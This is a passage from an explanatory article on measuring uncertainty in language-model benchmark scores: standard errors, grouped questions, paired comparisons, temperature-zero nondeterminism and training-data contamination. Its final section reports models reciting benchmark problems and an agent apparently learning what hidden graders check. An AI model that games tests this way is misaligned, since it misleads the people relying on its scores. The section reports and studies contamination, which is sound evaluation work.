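| Source | Evaluation | 500 questions, one run | 500 questions, five runs | 5,000 questions, five runs |
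|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Type A | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.55 |
| Variation between runs | Type A | 1.10 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Prompt wording | Type B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Combined | | 2.14 | 1.90 | 0.83 |

With 500 questions, prompt wording adds only 0.1 points to the 1.80. With 5,000 questions, it is the largest entry, so the tester would gain more from trying more wordings than from adding questions.

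The right standard error for model A depends on what the reader wants to know:

| Question | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| How far does one run typically fall from A's benchmark accuracy? | 1.10 |
| What is A's benchmark accuracy, given five runs? | 0.49 |
| What is A's generalized accuracy with this prompt, given one run? | 2.05 |
| What is A's generalized accuracy with this prompt, given five runs? | 1.80 |
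| What is it with other sensible wordings, given five runs? | 1.90 |

The uncertainty budget for a broader claim has to include more sources of uncertainty, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) does for a leaderboard that combines nine benchmarks. Adding tasks reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. To claim that one model is better than another on benchmarks and scaffolds in general, a tester has to add benchmarks and scaffolds.

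If a model judge marked the answers, the uncertainty budget would need a row for the judge too. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against running statistical tests on a judge's raw scores. In one demonstration, a judge in "substantial agreement" with people would still have led a researcher to publish a difference that did not exist. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, in which people mark a sample of the answers. In the simplest form, the tester averages the human mark minus the judge's mark over that sample, then adds the result to the judge's overall average. This correction is itself uncertain. If people marked 100 of A's answers and disagreed with the judge on ten, the correction's standard error would be about 3 points, more than the rest of A's budget combined.

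### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the benchmark's writers chose each question independently. But many benchmarks include several questions about one passage, or one question translated into several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so five questions about one passage give less information than five about different passages.

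Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. To calculate it, the tester takes every pair of questions in the same group and multiplies the two marks' deviations from the overall average. The tester sums these products, counting each pair twice, divides the sum by *n*², and adds the result to the square of the ordinary standard error. The clustered standard error is the square root of this total. It is larger than the ordinary one if answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, because the products are then mostly positive, but the two are similar if the answers are unrelated, because the products roughly cancel out.

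Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

On DROP, ignoring the groups would make the score look three times as precise as it is.

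When every group has the same number of questions, *m*, a shortcut is to multiply the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between marks within a group. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Suppose model A's 500 questions were about 100 passages, with five questions each and a correlation of 0.3. The design effect would be 2.2, and the single-run standard error would rise from 2.05 to 3.04 points, about what 227 independent questions would give.

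The same formula explains the pooling mistake, because five answers to one question are also a group. Their correlation is 0.15/0.21, or 0.71, which gives a design effect of 3.86. Multiplying the pooled 0.92 by the square root of 3.86 gives 1.80 again.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested how much grouping matters on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that fills templates of school word problems with different names and numbers. A small mathematics model's score varied by 2.7 points from draw to draw when Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from ten templates. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of choosing them at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

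With few groups, the clustered calculation becomes unreliable. Qiu tested this with the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing at random, with replacement, from the data already collected. When whole groups were drawn this way, nominal 95% intervals contained the right value 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% of the time with two software projects, and never with one project, because a single project contains no information about how projects differ. Estimating the design effect from other data solved this problem. On SWE-bench, intervals widened using the results of ten earlier systems contained the right value at least 93% of the time.

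Whether to allow for grouping also depends on the measurand. A company that cares only about those two software projects doesn't need to allow for other projects.

### Small benchmarks

The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is too inaccurate for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, which are common now that good questions need expert writers.

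Suppose a model gets 27 of 30 questions right. The usual formula gives a standard error of 5.5 points and an interval from 79.3% to 100.7%, which extends above the maximum possible score. If the model got all 30 right, the formula would give a standard error of zero, wrongly implying that its true accuracy is certain to be 100%.

The trouble is that the formula estimates the scatter from the observed score. A model with a true accuracy of 75% would scatter more than one with a true accuracy of 90%, so it could reach 27 more easily than the formula allows. The Wilson interval tests each possible accuracy with its own scatter and keeps those for which 27 would not be surprising. The limits are

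(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96,

which gives 74.4% to 96.5%. At the lower limit, the standard error would be 8.0 points, and the observed 90% lies exactly 1.96 of these above 74.4%. For a perfect 30 out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 88.6% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates this with the results. For 27 correct answers out of 30, it gives 74.2% to 96.4%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. In their simulations, both methods worked well at every sample size they tried. The usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and the bootstrap interval also fell short of 95%. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, and wrote software that reports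 no statistics for fewer than 15.

Miller and Wang accept the usual formula when there are enough questions. For model A, it gives an interval of 66.0% to 74.0%, and the Wilson interval is 65.8% to 73.9%, so the choice hardly matters. But the Wilson interval takes no extra work, and a tester who uses it doesn't have to decide how many questions are enough. It doesn't account for grouped questions, though. For small benchmarks with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave reliable intervals.

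An interval can also show that a seemingly surprising result is ordinary. *GSM-Symbolic* created 50 versions of a 100-question test and called the differences between a model's scores noteworthy. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, points out that these differences were to be expected. Llama 3 8B answered 74 of the 100 original questions correctly, which gives a Wilson interval of about 65% to 82%. Its scores on the new versions fell within that interval, ranging from about 69% to 81%.

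### Comparing two models on the same questions

Model B takes the same 500-question test once and scores 72.4%, 2.4 points more than A. Deciding whether this gap is real is the step that physics students found hardest. It is easier with the results for individual questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 320 | 30 |
| A wrong | 42 | 108 |

A paired comparison looks at the difference between the models on each question. The difference is 1 on the 42 questions that only B got right, −1 on the 30 that only A got right, and 0 on the rest. Its variance is

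42/500 + 30/500 − (12/500)² = 0.143,

so the standard error of the gap is √(0.143/500), or 1.69 points. The gap is about 1.4 standard errors from zero, a ratio that statisticians call *z*, and its 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 5.7 points. B may well be better, but the test hasn't established it.

A quick version uses only the two counts, dividing their difference by the square root of their sum. This gives (42 − 30)/√72, which is also about 1.4. An exact version, McNemar's test, treats the 72 disagreements as coin tosses. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about one time in five.

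Anyone who knows only the two scores has to use the weaker unpaired test. B's standard error is 2.00 points, and the standard error of the gap is √(2.05² + 2.00²), or 2.86 points. That makes *z* about 0.8 and the interval −3.2 to 8.0 points. The unpaired test would need about 1,430 questions for each model to match the paired test's precision.

Pairing helps because the models tend to get the same questions wrong. If the 500 questions happen to be easy, both scores rise and the gap changes little. Miller's general formula for the squared standard error of the gap is SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation. The correlation between A's and B's marks is 0.65. Miller recommends that developers publish these correlations so that readers without the individual results can still make a paired comparison.

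### Run-to-run noise in paired comparisons

Wang applied paired comparison to more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that when two models have similar scores, the standard error of the gap between them is roughly the standard error of one model's score. For A and B, this rule of thumb gives 2.05 points, which is somewhat more than the correct 1.69 but much closer than the unpaired 2.86. A reader needs only a score and the number of questions to apply the rule to a published table, provided both models answered the same questions once.

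The rule rests on Wang's finding that a model's probability of success is near 0 or 1 on most questions, in a pattern that fits a beta distribution. In the version of the distribution that Wang used, half of the variance *p*(1 − *p*) is between questions and half is between runs. If each question is equally hard for both models, subtracting one model's score from the other's removes the variance between questions. The variance between runs doesn't cancel, because the two models' runs vary independently, so the two halves add up to *p*(1 − *p*).

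Wang's more important finding is that in paired comparisons, run-to-run noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of that from the runs. For two versions of a coding model that started training from the same checkpoint, it was about a sixth of that from the runs. Comparing these two versions on SWE-bench Verified gave a *z* of 1.7 with one answer per question, and 3.5 when Wang averaged the results over five successive checkpoints.

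This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that repeated runs narrow the interval for one model's score very little. Most of the uncertainty in a single model's score comes from how hard the questions happen to be. Pairing removes most of that uncertainty and leaves the uncertainty from variation between runs.

Suppose B's marks, like A's, have a run-to-run variance of 0.06. Run-to-run variation in the two models then accounts for 0.12 of the paired variance of 0.143, and the choice of questions accounts for the other 0.023. Running each model five times would reduce the standard error of the gap by 42%, from 1.69 to 0.97 points, but that of A's own score by only 12%, from 2.05 to 1.80. If the gap were still 2.4 points after five runs, *z* would be about 2.5 and the interval would run from 0.5 to 4.3 points, which would be fairly good evidence that B is better.

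Wang's figures for HumanEval show the combined gain from the two methods. They are for models that solve about half of the 164 problems. The last column gives the smallest gap whose 95% interval would exclude zero.

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 | 2–4 |

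The rule of thumb has exceptions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run-to-run noise was larger than noise from the choice of questions at a temperature of 0.8, but smaller at 0.2. Total noise was about the same at both temperatures, so lowering the temperature did not make single-run comparisons more precise. The rule also fails for multiple-choice tests on which models do little better than guessing. All of Wang's data come from benchmarks with right and wrong answers, and the calculations don't allow for grouped questions.

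A tester who averages the results is also choosing to measure expected accuracy on a single try. Someone who can reliably check many tries may care more about pass@k, and Wang notes that the model with the lower average can have the higher pass@k.

For multiple-choice questions, Miller suggests a way to remove run-to-run noise without repeating the questions. If the model answers with a single letter and no reasoning, the tester can score each question by the probability the model gives to the correct letter. But Hua and colleagues found that such probabilities can be a poor guide to the answer a model would write out, so this method may replace random error with systematic error.

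### How many questions or runs a comparison needs

A tester can do this calculation before spending any money. Let *ω*² be the paired variance from the choice of questions, *σ*² the two models' run-to-run variances added together, *K* the number of runs of each model, and *δ* the true gap. Miller's formula for the number of questions is then

*n* = 7.85 × (*ω*² + *σ*²/*K*)/*δ*².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap, in the sense that the interval will exclude zero. For A and B, *ω*² is 0.023 and *σ*² is 0.12:

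| Runs of each model | Standard error of the gap with 500 questions | Smallest gap 500 questions would usually detect | Questions needed for a gap of 2.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 4.7 | 1,950 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 2.7 | 650 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 2.4 | 480 |
| No limit | 0.68 | 1.9 | 320 |

So if B really is 2.4 points better, one run of each model on 500 questions was a poor test, but about nine runs of each would have had a fair chance of showing the difference. If the true gap is one point, the tester would need at least 1,800 questions even with unlimited runs, and more than 11,000 with one run of each model.

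In Miller's own example, detecting a 3-point gap between models with less similar results takes at least 969 questions, even without any run-to-run noise. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. That may be too expensive for agent tasks, so developers of agent benchmarks will often have to rely on pairing and repetition, or accept that they can't detect small gaps.

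The best division between questions and runs depends on their costs. If new questions were free, the tester should run each one once, since 2,500 questions answered once would give A's score a standard error of 0.92 points and 500 questions answered five times give 1.80. Questions are rarely free. For one model's generalized accuracy, Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs as the square root of

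(run-to-run variance/variance between questions) × (cost of a question/cost of an answer).

For model A, the best number of runs is 2 if a question costs ten times as much as an answer, and about 6 if it costs a hundred times as much. For the comparison of A and B, the adapted formula gives about 5 runs of each model in the first case and about 16 in the second, because more of the uncertainty comes from the runs. Zhou and colleagues found that precision changes slowly around the best number, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough.

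A tester interested only in a fixed set of questions and planned runs can save money by observing only some of the runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) chooses which tasks and runs to observe before seeing any results. With 1,100 answers, its intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 set-ups, by a median of 30.6%. These intervals are for the score the complete plan would have produced, so they don't cover new questions.

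### Overlapping intervals and long leaderboards

Many readers compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap, but this method often misses real differences. A's single-run interval is 66.0% to 74.0% and B's is 68.5% to 76.3%. These overlap a great deal, and in this case it is correct to conclude that the gap is unproven.

B would have to lead by 7.9 points, the sum of the half-widths, for the two intervals to separate. An unpaired test requires a lead of about 5.6 points, because independent errors partly cancel. A paired test requires 3.3 points with one run of each model and 1.9 with five. With one run of each, checking for overlap therefore requires a lead about 2.4 times as large as the paired test does.

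*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives an example of two independent studies with intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84. The intervals overlap, but if the studies' true values were equal, a difference this large would arise only about 3% of the time. The guide adds that if one study's interval contains the other's estimate, the difference will not be significant at the 5% level. This is true of independent studies but can fail for paired ones. After five runs, A's interval would be 66.5% to 73.5%, which contains B's 72.4%, but the paired comparison would still favour B.

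Intervals that don't overlap are good evidence of a difference if the tester calculated them for the right measurand. The five-run intervals for benchmark accuracy would extend about one point each side of A's 70% and B's 72.4%, so they would not overlap. They would show that B does better on these 500 questions, but the reader would still need the paired comparison to judge whether B does better on other questions.

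Comparing many models on a leaderboard increases the chance of finding a false difference. If a tester makes 36 independent comparisons between equally good models and uses 95% intervals for each, the chance of at least one false difference is 84%. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), which compares ways of putting multiple-choice questions to models, makes 36 comparisons on each benchmark. For each comparison, it counts the questions that the new method "broke" and "fixed" and applies McNemar's exact test. It then uses Holm's correction, which accepts the most convincing result only if chance would produce one as extreme less than 0.05/36 of the time, the next only if less than 0.05/35 of the time, and so on until one fails. Arawjo notes that simpler corrections, such as applying the 0.05/36 threshold to every comparison, are too strict when the comparisons share questions.

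Even without a correction, many leaderboard ranks may be uncertain. Zhou and colleagues ranked their 16 models and compared each with the next one down, using paired comparisons and all five runs. They could separate only 3 of the 15 neighbouring pairs at the 95% level, and the top three models were statistically tied. The 95% interval for a model's rank covered two to four places for all but one model.

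## Models that give the same answer every time

The intervals calculated so far allow for luck in the model's runs and in the choice of questions. Some testers try to remove the first kind by making the model repeat its answers exactly, but the second kind remains even if they succeed. A model that scores 82.4% on Monday and again on Friday, with the same 88 questions wrong, could still score differently on another set of questions, so the matching scores don't show that the point paradigm is right.

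### Why temperature zero still varies

The usual way to get the same answer from a model every time is to set the temperature to zero. The software then always picks the most likely next token, a method called greedy decoding. In theory this should produce identical answers, but in practice they still vary, as in the two runs on Django that Bjarnason and colleagues traced.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports sending a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

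The variation starts with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. If it keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010, so the order of the additions changes the total. A model performs an enormous number of additions for each token, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide which one gets the higher probability.

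The order changes because the software splits up its additions differently depending on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The answer to one request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers instead blame graphics processors, which do thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in any sequence. Thinking Machines Lab found that this was not the cause: when it repeated a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor, every result was identical to the last bit.

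Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations involved so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that such settings reduce a server's output by about a third and that hosted services don't guarantee identical answers. It quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that, even at temperature zero, "results will not be fully deterministic".

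### How much the scores move

A change in the wording of an answer often doesn't change the score. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on accuracy by running four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. They also varied the precision of the arithmetic, from the 16-bit format that most systems use (BF16) to a 32-bit format that keeps more digits. The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the 12 combinations, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

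| Model | AIME'24, 16-bit | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, 16-bit | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, and tossing a coin for each would give a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Twelve scores give only a rough estimate, but greedy decoding clearly did not remove the luck from the first model's results. The two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer, so their outputs have many more chances to diverge. At one point where two answers to the same question diverged, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.8% and "have" 43.9% on one system, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% on another.

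These figures include the effect of changing the hardware, so a tester who repeats a run on one machine should usually see less variation. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, calls temperature zero "near-deterministic" and predicts that the remaining variation will fall on the few items where the model gives two options nearly equal probability. That is plausible for short answers, but in a long chain of reasoning, one such near-tie early on can change everything that follows. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites repeated tests at temperature zero in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages.

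Many recent models don't allow temperature zero. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature the user sets, and it reports the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave models a graduate economics exam, found that OpenAI's own interface rejects a temperature setting for its reasoning models, but that the same request succeeds through OpenRouter. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the company's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. A tester can therefore report in good faith that a test ran at temperature zero when the model was sampling normally.

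Model judges also differ in how consistently they mark the same essay. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had three models each mark 15 law essays three times at temperature zero, on a scale from 0 to 10. The standard deviation of the marks for the same essay averaged 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 Pro. The temperature setting may not have been applied to GPT-5.4 Pro if OpenAI's rule for reasoning models covers it.

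In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) had each of four OpenAI models grade the homework of 23 machine-learning students five times. GPT-4.1, at a low temperature, gave 15 students the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than 1 point. GPT-5, which requires a temperature of 1, gave only three students the same total every time, and one student's total varied by 5 points. Hajizada and colleagues attribute the difference to temperature. But GPT-4.1 mini, which also supports low temperatures, gave only 11 students the same total every time, so the choice of model matters too.

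### Indecision that greedy decoding hides

Even when temperature zero works as intended, it can make a model look more certain than it is. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and gives the right answer a probability of 51% on one question and 49% on another. At temperature zero, it will get the first question right every time and the second wrong every time, although it is close to guessing on both.

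Miller advises testers not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise. In his example, the model's probabilities of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the questions. At temperature one, the variance of a single mark is 1/4, of which 1/6 comes from variation between runs and 1/12 from differences between questions. Repeated runs can average away the 1/6. At temperature zero, every probability above a half becomes 1 and every probability below a half becomes 0. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from differences between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce.

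With 500 such questions, the standard error for generalized accuracy is 2.2 points after one run at either temperature. More runs can reduce it towards 1.3 points at temperature one, but not at temperature zero, where every run gives the same scores.

The score can change as well. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the model's expected score at temperature one is 66.7%. Three-quarters of that range lies above one half, so greedy decoding scores 75%. Both scores are correct. The first is the chance that a user who samples one answer will get a right one, and the second is how often the model's most likely answer is right.

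In practice the shift tends to be smaller. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared four temperatures on 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature zero gave the highest accuracy in 60% of them, compared with the 25% expected if temperature made no difference. For the shorter documents, the best and worst temperatures typically differed by about 2 points. Miller's rounding is also exact only for one-token answers. In longer answers, greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which doesn't always lead to the most likely final answer.

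A company that will run its model at temperature zero should test it at temperature zero. If users will get the model's default temperature, a test at zero measures a system they won't be using.

### Two models with no scatter at all

A tester could make a model truly deterministic with controlled hardware and software like that of Thinking Machines Lab. One run would then give the model's exact benchmark accuracy. Its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain, as Wang shows with an example.

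Two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52 right, and neither ever changes an answer, so B leads by two on every repeat of the test. But if A has a 50% chance of being right on a newly drawn question of this kind, its number of correct answers on 100 new questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A could score 45 or 55 on another set without any change in the model.

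Chance can affect a comparison between models even when both are deterministic. Suppose one program always answers "true" and another always answers "false". If 52 of the 100 statements in a test are true, the first program wins by 52 to 48 on every run. On another 100 statements, of which 47 are true, it loses every time. Neither program can tell true statements from false ones, so the result depends only on which statements were chosen.

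The standard deviation of 5 applies to one model's score, so comparing A and B requires a further calculation. Wang supposes that each model's correct answers fall on random questions. The two would then disagree on about 50 questions, of which B would get 26 right and A would get 24. A fair coin tossed 50 times gives a split at least that uneven 89% of the time. Closer agreement between the models wouldn't show that B is better either. If they differed on only two questions and B got both right, the evidence would be as strong as two coin tosses coming up the same, which happens half the time.

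If two models' successes are unrelated, a test would need about 9,800 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points between them, according to the formula for planning a comparison.

### The display that always shows the same digits

Some instruments in physics laboratories behave like a deterministic model. A digital kitchen scale can too, and may read 250 g all ten times someone weighs the same bag of flour. JCGM (2008) says that the uncertainty is still not zero, because a range of masses produces the same reading. A scale that rounds to the nearest gram shows 250 g for anything between 249.5 g and 250.5 g. If every mass in that range is equally likely, the standard deviation is the width of the range divided by √12, which is 0.29 g. For any digital display, this part of the uncertainty is 0.29 times one step in the last digit. This calculation is a Type B evaluation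 of uncertainty.

Buffler, Allie and Lubben describe in *Teaching Measurement and Uncertainty the GUM Way* how the Cape Town course taught this point. The workbook asks students which digit would come next if the instrument were ten times as sensitive. Most easily see that every digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely. No instrument can show infinitely many digits, so a reading can only place the measurand within an interval, even when there is no other source of uncertainty. The course taught this before scatter because many students arrive at university believing that averaging deals with every error.

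The scale closely resembles greedy decoding because both round, and in both cases some noise can recover the information lost to rounding. If the bag weighs 250.3 g and the table shakes enough, the display will flicker between neighbouring values, and their average will approach 250.3 g. Similarly, repeated runs at temperature one can show that a model is right 51% of the time on a question it always gets right at temperature zero.

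The scale example matches Wang's less closely, because the experimenter is uncertain about the missing digits of this bag's weight, while Wang's tester is uncertain about questions that nobody asked. JCGM discusses a closer case, the chemical analysis of natural materials, which often vary from place to place. A laboratory might get the same result every time it analyses one spoonful of ore, but to say anything about the whole deposit, it also has to estimate how well the spoonful represents the deposit.

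So the analogy with the ball and the ramp fails in one respect. The ball's landing points scatter, so the experimenter can see that one reading is not enough, but a tester who reruns a deterministic model sees no scatter. The tester still needs an interval, because it describes what can be inferred from the score, and that inference can be uncertain even when the score never changes.

A model can give the same answer every time and still deviate systematically. In the study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was almost perfectly consistent as a judge. It gave 5.5 to an essay that three trained examiners had marked 1, 7 and 8. The examiners disagreed about how much to deduct for a missing citation, and the official rules set no amount, so the judge's consistency isn't evidence that 5.5 is the right mark.

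### When the fixed questions are all that matters

Sometimes nobody needs to infer anything about other questions. Wang's examples are a driving theory test with a published list of questions, and major open problems such as P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. A learner who only wants to pass the theory test needs only the answers to the listed questions. If the exam used all 100 of them, a deterministic model that gets 52 right in practice would get 52 right in the exam and beat a model that gets 50. The point reading is correct here, and the learner doesn't need an interval for new questions. The licensing authority wants to measure whether people can drive safely, so for its purposes the questions represent all the situations a driver may meet.

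A company that cares only about its own 500 routine queries is in the same position as the learner. If the model is deterministic and the marking is correct, the model's score on those queries has no uncertainty.

The score remains exact only while the system and the queries stay the same. Wang calls fixing the seed or lowering the temperature "brittle", because it works only for exactly the same model. An updated model may answer differently, and Yuan and colleagues' results show that moving the same model to other processors can change some answers. If the company starts to receive other queries, the original 500 become a sample again.

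### Questions that nobody drew at random

The standard deviation of 5 in Wang's example depends on treating the 100 questions as a random sample from a larger population. Test writers rarely choose questions that way, and Miller calls the population hypothetical. A critic can therefore object that nothing random happens when a deterministic model answers hand-picked questions, so the 5 describes variation from a random draw that never took place.

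The objection is partly right, because the interval's "95%" is the success rate of a procedure that the benchmark's writers didn't follow. The interval also doesn't show whether their choice of questions was biased. If they kept only questions that an earlier version of model A had got wrong, the test would probably be unfair to A, and adding more questions chosen the same way would not remove the bias.

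But the objection doesn't justify the point reading. If the questions are too unrepresentative to support an interval, they are also too unrepresentative to show that B will do better on other questions. The critic can say only that B got 52 of these questions right and A got 50. Any broader claim requires assuming that the 100 questions resemble the rest. Treating the score as exact means assuming that they resemble the rest perfectly, which is a much stronger assumption than that they do so about as well as a random sample would.

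People who measure physical quantities have the same difficulty. JCGM says that the uncertainty of the measurement method itself may be the hardest to evaluate, since other methods, some of them unknown, might be equally valid and give systematically different results. Nobody can randomly sample unknown methods, but JCGM's guide still requires an estimate of this uncertainty, based on what the experimenter knows. Buffler and colleagues explain that the guide uses probability to model knowledge based on the available information, so a probability doesn't have to be a frequency.

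On that view, the 5 doesn't require the questions to have been drawn at random. Testers can treat these questions like random draws unless they have a reason to think the questions favour one model. If they do, they should add an entry to the uncertainty budget. The drawback is that the interval then depends on a judgement, and other people may judge differently.

The uncertainty calculated for random sampling is also usually a useful minimum. If random sampling could easily produce a two-point gap between equally good models, a less careful choice of questions can't make the gap more convincing. But if a benchmark's writers deliberately balanced its topics and levels of difficulty, its questions may represent the subject better than a random sample of the same size, and the usual interval may then be too wide.

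Further tests can replace some of the judgement. JCGM recommends measuring the same quantity by different methods, or in different laboratories, to find systematic effects that can't be detected with a single method. For a benchmark, a second team could write new questions to the same specification without seeing the first set. If the models' scores on the two sets differed by much more than expected from the standard errors, the writers' choices would be the likely cause. Some testers can also avoid the objection by drawing questions at random from a real population, such as a year of customer queries.

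## Scores tuned to the benchmark

Developers see benchmark scores while they are still building the system. They change the training, the prompt or the scaffold, test again, and keep whatever raised the score. Some of the improvement may apply only to the benchmark, and repeated runs can then agree closely on a score that is higher than the system would get on other questions. The ramp experiment doesn't have this problem, because the distance the ball travels doesn't depend on which metre stick the experimenter uses.

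Suppose a model would answer 70% of new questions correctly, but 100 of a benchmark's 500 questions were in its training data and it always gets those right. If it gets 70% of the other 400, its expected score is 380 out of 500, or 76%. That is its true benchmark accuracy, but 6 points above its generalized accuracy. This deviation is systematic, so more runs wouldn't reduce it. With model A's run-to-run variance on the other 400, the standard deviation between runs would fall from 1.10 to 0.98 points, because results on the memorized questions wouldn't vary.

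### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on text from the internet, which includes many benchmarks and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. As *Test of Time* (2025) notes, most developers of leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to look for contamination indirectly.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect of contamination by deliberately contaminating a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus six mathematics and science benchmarks, each repeated three times. The clean copy averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks and the contaminated copy 53.3%. The gain was 18 points on one mathematics competition and zero on another. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples,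 averaged 61.2%, so a high score alone isn't a sign of contamination.

Some models can recite problems from the benchmarks used to test them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training. Testers usually show a base model a few solved examples and a new question, then cut it off after its answer. Here the researchers let the models keep writing. After solving one problem from HumanEval, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems in order, with the official solutions and the original's misspelling "examble". It reproduced 96% of HumanEval's problems and 80% of those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval's problems and 0.8% of GSM8K's.

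The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. But 68.6% isn't a good estimate of its ability either. On HumanEval, for example, its score fell from 100% to 3.7% because it had reproduced all but six of the 164 problems. It solved the other six. The recalculated score would be accurate only if the model could not otherwise have solved any problem it had memorized, and the original only if memorizing made no difference. Its accuracy on new problems probably lies in between. The six unreproduced problems don't show where, because the model may have trained on them without reproducing them.

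Less extreme contamination may add only a few points. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looked for copies of 513 MMLU questions and classed 13.8% of the questions as contaminated. It estimated that contamination raised accuracy by 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject area. The models it tested, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old.

Agents can also learn what a hidden grader checks. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't specify the singers' ranges. *Benchleaking* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list its instructions, included all four ranges that the hidden tests enforce. In ordinary attempts, the model mentioned hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. A model judge counted these mentions, and a model could guess some of the rules, since harmony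 textbooks give standard vocal ranges. The increase between versions is therefore stronger evidence of learning than any single case.

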